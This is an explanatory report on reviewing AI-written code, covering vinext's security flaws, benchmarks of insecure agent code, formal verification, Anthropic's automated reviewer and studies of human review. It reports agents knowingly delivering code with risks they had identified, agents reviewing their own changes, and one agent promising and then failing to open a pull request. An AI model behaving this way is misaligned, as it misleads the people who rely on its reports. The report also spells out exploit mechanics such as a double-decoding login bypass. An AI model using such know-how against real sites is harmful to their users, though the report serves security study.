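Cloudflare said vinext covered 94% of the Next.js 16 API. That figure includes features with only partial support, according to the project's early README (its introductory page), *vinext*, so it doesn't show how closely each feature matches Next.js. The README's answer to "Who is reviewing this code?" was "Mostly nobody", and it named the test suite as the main check on quality. In Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard*, Cloudflare's technology chief, Dane Knecht, says that no human hands had been on the keyboard.

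The launch post opened with the claim that customers were already running vinext in production. The Pragmatic Engineer objected that the customer named later in the post was running a beta site. Faulkner did warn there that vinext was experimental and had not yet handled meaningful traffic.

The $1,100 also excludes the cost of defining correct behavior. The Pragmatic Engineer counts about 194,000 lines in the core of Next.js and 308,000 lines of tests, compared with 67,000 lines in vinext. Vercel had spent ten years producing the code, documentation and tests that Cloudflare could check against. Faulkner acknowledges this and says the project would have gone much less well without the documentation, the tests, the underlying build tool or a recent enough model.

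### Checking an API step by step

An API conformance check starts from the published interface, or contract. Suppose the shop's contract includes these two lines:

```
POST /orders with a valid code:    201, the order and its total
POST /orders with an expired code: 400, error "code_expired"
```

The numbers are standard web status codes. A 201 means the server created something, a 400 means the request was invalid, and a 500 means the server failed. The check has four steps.

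1. **Take the contract.** If the team keeps it in a form that a program can read, a tool can list every operation, its required fields and its promised answers.
2. **Generate requests.** Valid ones cover each operation with ordinary and extreme values, such as a basket with one item or a thousand. Invalid ones break one rule at a time, for example by leaving out the basket or sending a word where a number belongs. The tool can't guess which codes have expired, so somebody has to put an expired code in the test database first.
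3. **Compare the results.** The tool compares the status, the content, the error and the side effects, meaning whatever the request changed in the database or in other services.
4. **Run existing client programs.** The team runs programs that already use the API against the new version, as StrongDM did with client libraries and its copied services.

For step three, the tool orders a $12.70 basket with WINTER15, a code that expired in March:

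```
POST /orders
{ "items": ["mug"], "code": "WINTER15" }
```

Suppose the agent's new version saves the order first, checks the code afterwards and then crashes:

| What to compare | What should happen | What the new version does |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 400 | 500 |
| Content and error | `code_expired` | A general error page |
| Side effects | No order and no charge | No charge, but an unpaid order stays in the database |
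| Existing client program | Shows the customer that the code has expired | Sends the order four more times |

The client program retries the order because a server fault is often temporary, whereas an invalid request will fail every time. The shop ends up with five unpaid orders from one customer. If the agent corrects only the status and the error, the client will stop retrying, but each expired code will still leave one unpaid order, which a check that covers only the server's responses will miss.

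If the old version still runs, a team can also send every request to both versions and compare the responses. This covers behaviour that nobody wrote down, but it will also flag differences that don't matter.

Checking conformance is the easiest kind of behaviour review to automate because the expected answer exists before the test starts and a program can compare the output with it exactly, without a person judging screenshots or clicking through a checkout. The maker of the original software can also supply the tests. For example, Next.js' *Testing Adapters* describes how to run the framework's end-to-end tests against adapters, the programs that adapt Next.js to a particular hosting platform.

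A conformance check can miss harmful behavior because a contract seldom lists what must never happen. Suppose the shop's contract specifies a 201 response for any correct request to create a discount code. If the permission check is missing, an ordinary customer can create a code and get a 201, and the conformance check still passes.

Part of this gap is easy to close. If the API has 20 operations and three kinds of caller (visitor, customer and administrator), there are 60 combinations, and one successful request per operation covers only 20 of them. Once someone has written down who may do what, a tool can test the other 40. Faults that involve several requests are harder to find, for instance when one customer places an order and another can read it. Two weeks after the vinext post, Cloudflare (2026) announced a scanner for flaws in an API's logic, which uses AI to map how requests depend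 on one another.

### What outsiders found in vinext

Hacktron, which sells AI security testing, started looking for such faults as soon as it saw the announcement. In *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare’s vinext*, Pedhapati and Jaiswal describe leaving their tool to run on the framework overnight. The tool reported 45 findings. They confirmed 24 by hand and rated four as critical, though many of the 24 share a cause.

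Vercel also looked for vulnerabilities, and its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, posted as rauchg that the company had reported seven to Cloudflare, two of them critical. Hacktron and Vercel both had something to gain from bad news about vinext, but they worked separately and found some of the same flaws, and Hacktron published requests that anyone could repeat.

The worst flaw mixed up users' sessions, the records that keep people logged in. A server works on many requests at once and has to keep their data apart. Vinext's method for this wasn't available on Cloudflare's own servers, so every request fell back on a single shared store. If Alice's request was waiting for a database, Bob's could overwrite the store, and Alice's would then continue with Bob's session. The tests sent one request at a time, so they never triggered the flaw.

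Another flaw let visitors past a login check. Web addresses can contain coded characters, in which `%61` stands for "a" and `%25` for the percent sign itself. Suppose a site demands a login for every address that begins with `/admin`:

```
the visitor asks for        /%2561dmin
vinext decodes it once      /%61dmin    (the login check sees no "/admin")
vinext decodes it again     /admin      (the visitor gets the page)
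```

Pedhapati and Jaiswal note that the code was correct at each stage. The fault was that two stages treated the address differently, which is hard to spot in a diff that shows only one of them.

A third flaw was in how vinext stored responses from other services. To save time, it reused a stored response when the same request came up, but it didn't check who was asking, so the first user's profile could go to everyone who asked after that. Next.js has a safeguard against this that, according to Pedhapati and Jaiswal, grew out of earlier incidents and appears in neither its documentation nor its tests. According to its README, vinext probably wouldn't copy behaviour missing from the Next.js documentation. In this case that policy left out a protection, though it is sensible for harmless quirks.

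The fourth was a failure to match Next.js's documented behavior. Next.js runs a site's login check on every address unless the programmer limits it. By default, vinext skipped the check for all addresses beginning with `/api`, where sites often keep the data behind their pages. A single request for protected data without a login would have revealed the problem.

Short tests could have caught the other three faults as well. One would have two users send requests at the same moment, many times over. Another would try a dozen spellings of the protected page's address, and the third would have two users request their profiles one after the other. Running a program can reveal security faults, but vinext's tests were chosen to show that features worked, not that unauthorized users were kept out.

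Reading the code might also have caught some of these flaws. The `/api` exception is on a single line, and a reviewer who knew Next.js might well have questioned it. By the rule for when to read code, code that controls access is worth reading even after it passes its tests.

None of this proves that an engineer writing the code by hand would have done better. Pedhapati and Jaiswal say that first versions written by people are just as fragile. They showed their attacks on their own demonstration sites.

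### How Cloudflare responded

Cloudflare began fixing the flaws while Hacktron was still preparing its report. Pedhapati and Jaiswal say they never received an acknowledgement through either channel they checked, though the fixes appeared in the public repository. They published without Cloudflare's permission, arguing that the usual 90-day wait before publishing makes no sense for software that changes this fast.

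Cloudflare also changed who looks at the code. A later README, reproduced in Best of JS's *vinext*, no longer has the answer "Mostly nobody". People now review pull requests before merging, focusing on "behavior, structure, and long-term direction", and agents look for defects in each change and across the codebase. The test suite is still the main check. This is close to what Jain ended up recommending, but Cloudflare adopted it after the flaws came out.

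The project took much longer to mature than to build. Its first beta came about 20 weeks after the announcement, according to ITWriting's *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1*. The README still lists gaps and advises caution in production.

In May 2026 the comparison favored vinext. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) lists twelve newly disclosed flaws in Next.js and React, the library Next.js is built on. Three of them let requests bypass a site's middleware, the code that often contains its login check. Cloudflare said that vinext's latest release had none of the twelve. This is partly because vinext lacks some of the features involved. Next.js had such flaws despite ten years of development and a huge test suite.

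### A site that worked while its data lay open

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he hadn't written a line of its code. Agents could register, post and comment, so a test of those user flows would have passed.

Within days, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. The site's pages gave every visitor's browser a key to the database. That is normal with Supabase, the database service Moltbook used, as long as the owner sets rules about which records each visitor may see, but Moltbook had no such rules. This exposed about 1.5 million keys that agents used to identify themselves, along with some 35,000 email addresses and private messages. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours of hearing from Wiz.

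Adding the missing rules wouldn't have changed what honest users saw. A tester could have found the fault in minutes by taking the key from the page and requesting another user's messages.

### How often working code is insecure

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this combination is by testing the same code for both function and security. (Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI and hardly looking at the code.) The researchers took 186 features that programmers on open-source projects had first built with a security flaw and later repaired. They removed each feature and, without mentioning security, asked an agent to write it again. The best pairing of agent and model, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 11.8%. About four in five of its working solutions therefore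 contained a security flaw.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the idea with stronger models. It took 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages and turned each into three tasks: filling in a missing function, writing whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the program. Hidden functional tests checked whether the code worked, and hidden security tests attacked it as it ran. The six models produced working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for 25.1%.

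The score measures how agents perform when a feature has a known security risk and nobody mentions it, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of all agent-written code is insecure. Every task comes from a place where a real product had a vulnerability, and the researchers favoured difficult ones. An agent also failed if even one of the attacks in the security tests succeeded.

Such code can look good. In one solution, the model Kimi K3 rebuilt a feature that imports data from an uploaded archive, wrote 33 checks of its own, and found and fixed a fault with damaged files. The result passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because the standard function it chose for reading the files lets an attacker's upload create objects of any kind inside the program. Two other models used the safe version of the same function, but a reviewer watching a recording of a successful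 import would have seen no difference.

The results also varied with the kind of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Solutions that worked and were secure, all six models |
|---|---|
| Memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list | 34.3% |
| Injection, such as hiding a command in a form field | 23.9% |
| Access control, or who may do what | 18.3% |
| Tricking the server into contacting an address it shouldn't | 2.4% |
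| Revealing data that should stay private | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues explain that careful code tends to include protection against memory errors anyway. But protecting private data depends on a policy, which the agent can't find in the code if nobody has written it down. The shared profiles in vinext were a fault of this kind.

The researchers added one sentence to every task, telling the agent to make its code secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and the share of its working solutions with a security flaw fell from about 72% to 47%. Two other models improved nearly as much, but a fourth, DeepSeek V4 Pro, hardly changed. The added sentence did almost nothing to protect private data or prevent requests to forbidden addresses, because "be secure" doesn't specify which data is private.

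In 2025, when Zhao and colleagues had agents consider which weaknesses a feature might have, or told them the weaknesses outright, the code became more secure but the share that worked fell by seven points. In the newer study, the reminder lowered that share by no more than 1.5 points for the three models that benefited from it. *SecureVibe* (2026) reports that training agents to plan for security and write security tests improved both security and the share of code that worked.

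*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined 434 runs in which an agent had produced a vulnerability. In 90 of them, about a fifth, the agent had identified the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. A program that searches the agent's working notes for mentions of such risks could catch some of these cases without anyone reading the code.

A second model can also help. In Wu and colleagues' test, at least one of the six models produced a secure, working solution for 44% of the tasks, far more than any single model did, but all six failed on the rest.

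### Proving instead of testing

A test tries some inputs, while a mathematical proof can cover all of them. In a machine-checked proof, a program called a proof checker verifies every step. For the shop, one theorem might be that the server creates a discount code only when an administrator asks for it. Another might be that the Android app and the server calculate the same price for every basket, and trying to prove this would expose the rounding fault.

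In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He argues that the model's mistakes in writing the proof don't matter, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small conventional program, so at least for the proof itself, this also answers the objection that an AI reviewer shares the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code.

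*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites CompCert, a compiler from 2005, as one of the first large successes in proving real software correct. Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

AI has sharply reduced that cost. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude had to fix bugs it found before it could complete the proof. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

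Such a proof guarantees only what it states. Claude proved that test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof covers only programs that do one thing at a time. Within those limits, it is a much stronger result than any number of passed tests. But none of Hacktron's 24 findings in vinext was a memory error, and the worst of them appeared only when the server handled several requests at once.

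Somebody also has to check that the theorem means what people think it means. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes proving the mathematics behind the company's system VEIL. The work took one to two times as long as writing the paper about VEIL, and it uncovered a bug. But a mistake in the part of the proof that people have to take on trust, such as definitions, made one theorem weaker than the paper's claim. A proof checker can't catch that, because the weaker theorem is also true. Succinct found most of the problems only after building a tool that helped people read the statements, and recommends building one as early as possible.

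A useful theorem for vinext would be that the response one user gets never depends on another user's session. A proof that allowed for simultaneous requests would have ruled out both the mixed-up sessions and the shared profiles. It would not have covered the `/api` addresses, which needed a separate theorem.

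## Anthropic: an automated reviewer and a person who approves

Cloudflare eventually had people approve changes to vinext while agents searched those changes for defects. Anthropic, whose model Claude wrote vinext, reviews its own products in much the same way. An automated reviewer reads nearly every change, and a person then decides whether to merge it. This moves the reading of code from people to agents, whereas Jain and others argue for replacing it with checks of the running product.

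### How much code there is to review

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code the company merged. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives figures up to the second quarter of 2026. Later figures come from the company's share offering prospectus, which Montoro (2026) describes in the Infobae news article *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*.

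| Period | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Share of lines merged into production that Claude wrote | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| April to June 2026 | Code merged per day by "the typical engineer" | 8 times the 2024 level | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Share of code contributions that Claude wrote | Over 90% | Montoro |
| July to September 2026 | Average daily code contributed per engineer | Over 45 times the 2024 level | Montoro |

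The eightfold and 45-fold increases probably use different measures. If they used the same one, output per engineer would have risen more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. The prospectus gives an average, according to the sentence quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), and a few people running huge numbers of agents can raise an average. Suppose ten engineers each merged 100 lines a day in 2024, and nine of them now merge 800 while the tenth merges 37,800. The typical engineer's output has risen eightfold, but the average has risen 45-fold.

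That example is extreme, so heavy users are unlikely to explain the whole gap. As Montoro points out, the prospectus also doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes. The eightfold figure is a little unclear too, because the opening of Anthropic's essay calls it an average and compares it with 2021 to 2025 instead of 2024. Both numbers are evidence of very fast growth, but they can't be used to calculate how fast output grew over the summer.

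The rise from 80% to 90% has a similar problem. Anthropic's leaders had already estimated Claude's share of code at 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only lines merged into production, and Anthropic says it misses some of Claude's work.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

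An unnecessary line still takes a reviewer as long to read as a useful one. If Anthropic's engineers reviewed for 3.2 hours a week in 2024, as Google's once did, reading eight times as much code with the same care would take about 26 hours a week. Reading 45 times as much would take 144 of the week's 168 hours. Osmani, who works there, writes that nobody reads eight times as much code carefully.

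### How a change gets approved

In March 2026, after months of using the automated reviewer internally, Anthropic began selling it to other companies under the name Code Review. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) and the product's documentation, Anthropic's *Code Review*, describe how it works:

1. **Search.** When someone opens a pull request, several agents look for bugs at the same time. They read the change together with the rest of the codebase and look for faulty logic, security holes and damage to existing features.
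2. **Verify.** Agents check each suspected bug to filter out false alarms.
3. **Report.** The reviewer ranks the remaining bugs by severity. It posts a summary, along with comments on the lines concerned.
4. **Decide.** A person approves the change or sends it back. The reviewer's findings neither approve a change nor block it.

Larger changes get more agents. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and usually costs $15 to $25. In the earlier example with better models, paying a person $50 to read a change was worthwhile only if a defect could cost at least $33,300. An automated review that found the same share of defects for $20 would be worthwhile if a defect could cost about $13,300 or more, so a team could afford to have far more of its changes read.

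Anthropic's customer course *AI in the PR review loop* shows how a team can adjust the process. A technical lead lists in a file which problems are important and which the reviewer should skip. The reviewer can also compare the code with a written specification and plan, as the engineers on Sora for Android did by hand. If a person tags Claude in a comment, Claude makes the correction. Claude can therefore write a change, review it and revise it before a person approves it.

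The person who approves a change decides how closely to review it. Osmani describes asking whether the change touches a sensitive part of the system and whether the automated tools are good enough for it. He considers it a good sign if the code passes its tests and then runs in production without problems, but it runs in production only after the person has approved it.

Anthropic gives two examples of bugs the agents caught that a person might have missed. In the first, an engineer changed a single line in a live service, the kind of change that colleagues usually approve quickly. The reviewer flagged that it would break the service's login system, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed. In the second, the reviewer was checking a change to the encryption code at TrueNAS, which makes data storage software. It found an older bug in nearby code that silently erased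 stored encryption keys every time the system synchronised. A person reading only the diff would have had little reason to look there.

### What the reviewer catches

The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% before it introduced the reviewer to 54% by March 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* takes the 16% to mean comments from people. If that is right, agents probably account for most of the increase, and people may be reading no more closely than before.

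The share also depends on the size of the changes:

| Size of change | Share with findings | Average findings per change |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 lines | 31% | 0.5 |
| Over 1,000 lines | 84% | 7.5 |

If agents submit larger changes, more of them will receive comments even if the reviewer gets no better. The reviewer reports more than one problem per 100 lines in small changes but fewer than 0.75 in large ones. Large changes may contain more simple, repetitive code, or the reviewer may miss more in them.

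Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. A low rate of false alarms matters because people soon ignore a tool that wastes their time, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. If a set of changes contains 200 bugs and the reviewer reports 120 problems, of which 119 are real, less than 1% of its findings are wrong, but it has missed 81 bugs. The rate also looks lower than it is if engineers ignore mistaken findings without marking them.

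Anthropic's analysis of past incidents on claude.ai, the website where people use Claude, is the closest thing to a measure of how many bugs the reviewer misses. If the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind those incidents, it would have missed about two thirds.

All of these bugs had already got past Anthropic's earlier checks, including human ones, so a third isn't the reviewer's catch rate for bugs in general, and it might do better on ordinary ones. But a warning prevents an incident only if somebody acts on it, and on a large change the important warning may be one of seven or eight.

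Anthropic also presents these bugs as mistakes that its engineers made and Claude caught. Claude now writes most of the code, and it may be worse at finding its own mistakes than people's. Jain raised this objection to AI reviewers in general, and the incident analysis can't show whether it applies to Claude.

Even a good reviewer can fall behind when the amount of code grows this fast. Suppose the company merges eight times as many lines, and each line is as likely as before to cause an incident. If the reviewer catches a third of the bugs that used to get through, incidents would still rise to more than five times their old level. To keep them from rising, it would have to catch seven eighths of those bugs. The real increase should be smaller if Claude's code has improved or much of the extra code never reaches users, but a one-third catch rate still leaves many bugs for tests and gradual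 releases to catch.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in all these figures because it sells both the agent that writes the code and the reviewer that checks it. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November, it also offers about 801 million of its own shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before costs. The company publishes some less flattering information, such as its warning about counting lines. But it chose what to measure, and a low rate of rejected findings is easier to advertise than a count of missed bugs.

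### What the staff think of the code

Anthropic considers code good if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it. As evidence that Claude's code works, the company reports that employees correct Claude or take over from it less and less often. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

A second Claude counted a session as successful only if Claude had clearly done the task without needing correction. This is a reasonable measure of whether an agent can finish its work, but it detects hidden defects poorly because an engineer who overlooks a defect won't correct it. Corrections could therefore fall because the code has improved, because people are paying less attention, or both.

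Better evidence comes from the product itself. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of API errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. A reviewer can see that the errors have become rarer without reading 800 diffs, but someone should still check that the fixes removed the causes and didn't just stop the program from reporting errors.

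Staff disagree about how easy the code is to understand. Many believe that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Anthropic expects it to be better within a year. These are impressions, and people who now read less of the code have less to base them on. One employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. That sounds like the comprehension debt that Agarwal and colleagues describe, and it would make the next change harder to judge.

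### Human attention is still the limit

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic predicts that once Claude writes code as well as people do, people will stop writing it and only review it. If they can't keep up, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". Later in the essay, Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck, which it also said when it introduced Code Review in March.

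Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps you don't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can get. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two to review. If an agent cuts the writing to one hour, the change takes three hours instead of ten. Even if writing took no time, review would still take two hours, so the team could work at most five times as fast.

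An automated reviewer raises that limit only if people then spend less time on each change. If they read as closely as before and also work through the agents' comments, a review may take longer. If they use the time saved on finding bugs to understand more of the code, reviews don't get faster.

The bottleneck was still there in October 2026, seven months after Code Review went on sale. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that human attention limits what the company can get from its agents. By August, the agents that employees used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many employees instead build tools that show what the agents are doing, and they monitor the work as it moves from one agent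 to the next.

In its updated prospectus, quoted by Europa Press, Anthropic says it doesn't expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive generations of its most advanced models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. Requiring a person's approval doesn't guarantee meaningful oversight or understanding, since someone can approve a change after reading only the automated summary.

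Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish measures of how well they oversee their agents. Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators and give them access to internal data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They could then count the defects that both Claude and the person who approves the change miss.

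## What reviewers do and report when agents write the changes

Anthropic's account covers reviews at one company. Public repositories record part of what reviewers do elsewhere, and in two surveys reviewers described how they handle changes written with AI.

### Who reviews agents' changes in public projects

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the reviews of 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in popular GitHub projects:

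| Who left a recorded review | Pull requests | Share of all | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20,621 | 61.4% | |
| Only agents | 7,625 | 22.7% | 58.8% |
| People and agents | 4,034 | 12.0% | 31.1% |
| Only people | 1,316 | 3.9% | 10.1% |

The paper's table shows that 4,034 of the 12,975 reviewed pull requests, or about 31%, had mixed reviews; the 40.34% in its text is a misprint. People therefore left a visible trace on about one in six agent-written changes.

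They may have looked at many more. The person who maintains a project can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment, and Duma and colleagues had to count such changes as unreviewed. The data also come from the agents of 2025, and habits have changed since. By early 2026, most merged agent-written changes in the repositories that Agarwal and colleagues studied had a human review.

In projects that had both agent-written and human-written changes, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones, so the figures aren't evidence that people neglect changes because agents wrote them. The overall figure is low because people took part in reviewing only about 10% of changes in the remaining projects. Some of these projects may have a single developer who merges their own agent's work.

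The content of people's comments differed much more. In the projects with both agent-written and human-written changes, 26% of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Counting all human comments therefore overstates how much people evaluated the agents' code.

When an agent reviews agent-written code, it is often reviewing its own work. For *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 discussions about particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects. In 928 of them, an agent was the first to comment on agent-written code, and in 94% of those cases it had written the code itself. Jain's worry about shared blind spots applies fully to such reviews.

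Projects also adopted only 16.6% of the code that agents suggested in reviews, compared with 56.5% of the code that people suggested. A review by an agent therefore often leaves the code unchanged, though the agent's suggestions weren't necessarily wrong, since a busy maintainer may ignore a good one.

### Instant merges and long discussions

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied 33,707 pull requests from the same public collection and found that 28.3% merged within a minute of opening. Among those, the median pull request changed 68 lines, which would take 27 minutes to inspect at the pace Fagan recommended.

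Nearly all of the instant merges came from Codex. About 43% of its pull requests merged instantly, compared with 1% for the coding agent Devin and 0.1% for GitHub Copilot. Merge speed probably depends a lot on how people use each tool. Developers can read a change in Codex before opening a pull request, so some of the instant merges may have followed a careful review that GitHub didn't record.

The other pull requests took longer, and projects accepted 68.7% of them. Dao and colleagues write that agents frequently fail once a reviewer asks for improvements, and then abandon the change. Their own count suggests that outright abandonment is rare. Of the 2,364 pull requests that received human feedback, 3.8% were rejected and had no new work for more than 14 days after the feedback.

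They also built a model that predicts, when a pull request opens, whether it will be among the fifth that attract the most reviews and comments. The model uses facts such as the number of changed lines and the types of file. A maintainer who looked only at the 20% of changes it ranks highest would find 69% of the most-discussed ones. On later pull requests, the number of changed lines alone predicted almost as well as the model, though it did much worse in unfamiliar projects. But the model predicts how much discussion a change will cause, not how dangerous it is. The shop's missing permission check, for example, could be in a ten-line change that nobody comments on.

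Zhong and colleagues found that when people reviewed agent-written code, discussions had 11.8% more comments on average than when they reviewed human-written code. The difference is small: the average rose from 1.76 comments to about 1.97, or roughly one extra comment for every five discussions. The count also includes the agent's replies, so people may not have written any more comments themselves. Researchers have nonetheless cited the figure as a sign that agents' code takes more effort to review.

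Some of the extra comments were wasted. In one 16-turn discussion, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its change into a separate pull request. The agent said it would create one, then said it couldn't. Requests for explanation made up 17% of people's opening comments on agent-written code, compared with 31% on human-written code, perhaps because they expected less useful answers from agents.

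### Whether reviewers become less careful

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in the first seven months of 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

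The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Most of the increase is probably waiting time, because reviewers also wrote less, which is unlikely if they were reading more slowly.

Yu and colleagues think reviewers were getting used to approving agents' work, and two of their checks support this. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. A reviewer's approvals also depended more on how many agent-written changes they had seen than on the date, which is hard to explain if the agents were simply improving.

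But reviewers also write fewer comments when there is less to criticise, and some may have learned which tasks suit an agent. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality, so their data can't show whether reviewers were careless or had good reason to trust the agents.

### Who does the extra work

Agents reduce the effort of writing a change, but somebody else often has to check it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. Since agent-written changes became common in their projects, 78% had seen more pull requests that needed review, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. About a quarter considered careless AI-generated submissions from newcomers a major problem, and another third considered them a minor one.

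Respondents mostly complained about work that the author had skipped. A reviewer might have to work out why a change existed, run it, look for cases the tests left out, and find out whether anybody understood it. One respondent objected to a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Others said they gave detailed advice to people who had visibly made an effort, but when a change was pasted in, they only checked whether it was safe to merge.

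Few wanted to reject all such changes. Before starting a review, 67% wanted the tests to pass and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. If a newcomer seemed to have submitted an agent's work and moved on, 56% would first ask for proof that the newcomer understood it, and 13% would close the pull request if the code looked like unmodified AI output. The most common reason to postpone or skip a review, given by 65%, was a vague, generic description written by AI. A fluent description used to suggest that its author had thought about the change, but an agent can now write one in seconds.

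Some projects have turned such conditions into rules. Rahman and colleagues cite Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required a person to be involved. Defensive measures may also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Rahman and colleagues also cite Afroz and colleagues, who found that projects merged one-time contributors' changes about 18% less often than the researchers would otherwise have expected.

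### What developers at a large company report

Most of that evidence comes from open-source projects, where reviewers often deal with strangers. Newman and colleagues studied coworkers at a large software company, evidently Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code, collecting 2,590 usable responses between July 29 and August 21, 2026. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review, well above the average that Sadowski and colleagues had found at Google.

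Many of the questions asked respondents to compare reviewing now with reviewing before their colleagues wrote code with AI:

| Compared with before | Agree, or more often | Disagree, or less often |
|---|---|---|
| My reviewing has shifted toward higher-level concerns, such as design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| Changes are too large | 60% | 13% |
| It is harder to keep up with the volume and pace of reviews | 56% | 22% |
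| I spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem | 56% | 15% |
| The author can't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| I review less thoroughly than I wanted to | 47% | 19% |
| The code is subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| There is too little evidence of testing | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacks context that I need | 20% | 47% |

Respondents saw only some of these questions, so the 71% comes from 322 people, which gives a sampling error of about five percentage points. A bigger concern is that only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those struggling with reviews may have been more likely to respond.

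Reviewers' shift toward design and intent has both welcome and unwelcome causes. Some interviewees could leave small faults to an automated reviewer and think about the design and intent instead. Others had too much to read and could no longer look at the details. Some design discussions now happen during review because they didn't happen earlier. In the paper's table, 44% said authors discuss designs with them in advance less than they used to, while 20% disagreed. An agent can build a working version so quickly that an author may see no reason to discuss the design first.

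Reviewers were also under pressure to be quick. One interviewee said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". In the survey, 35% of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to.

Descriptions, however, now leave out needed context less often, and respondents were evenly split on whether evidence of testing had become rarer. Some interviewees still complained that the descriptions didn't explain why a change was needed and that some generated tests checked nothing useful, so AI may have made descriptions and tests more common without making them good.

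### Automated help and what else reviewers found useful

Four in five respondents had used AI to review code, most often to understand a change. Of those asked how it affected their reviews, 78% said it made them better and 4% said worse, while 68% said it made them faster and 11% said slower.

Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't. The tools may not be the cause, because overloaded reviewers have the most reason to try them. One interviewee had written a review agent after realising that reviews could take up eight hours a day. Still, the finding counts against the idea that an automated reviewer such as Anthropic's is enough to solve the problem of volume. Over half the respondents said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient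 after they had relied on AI.

Newman and colleagues also asked which other measures had helped. Each respondent could name two favourites among the measures they had used or seen in use:

| Measure | Used it or saw it used | Named it as most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
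| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Authors finish a change before asking for a review | 41% | 15% |

Three of these five measures return work to the author. A similar measure, having AI review a change before a person sees it, was also popular. Among respondents who answered the questions about AI tools, 69% had used it or seen it used.

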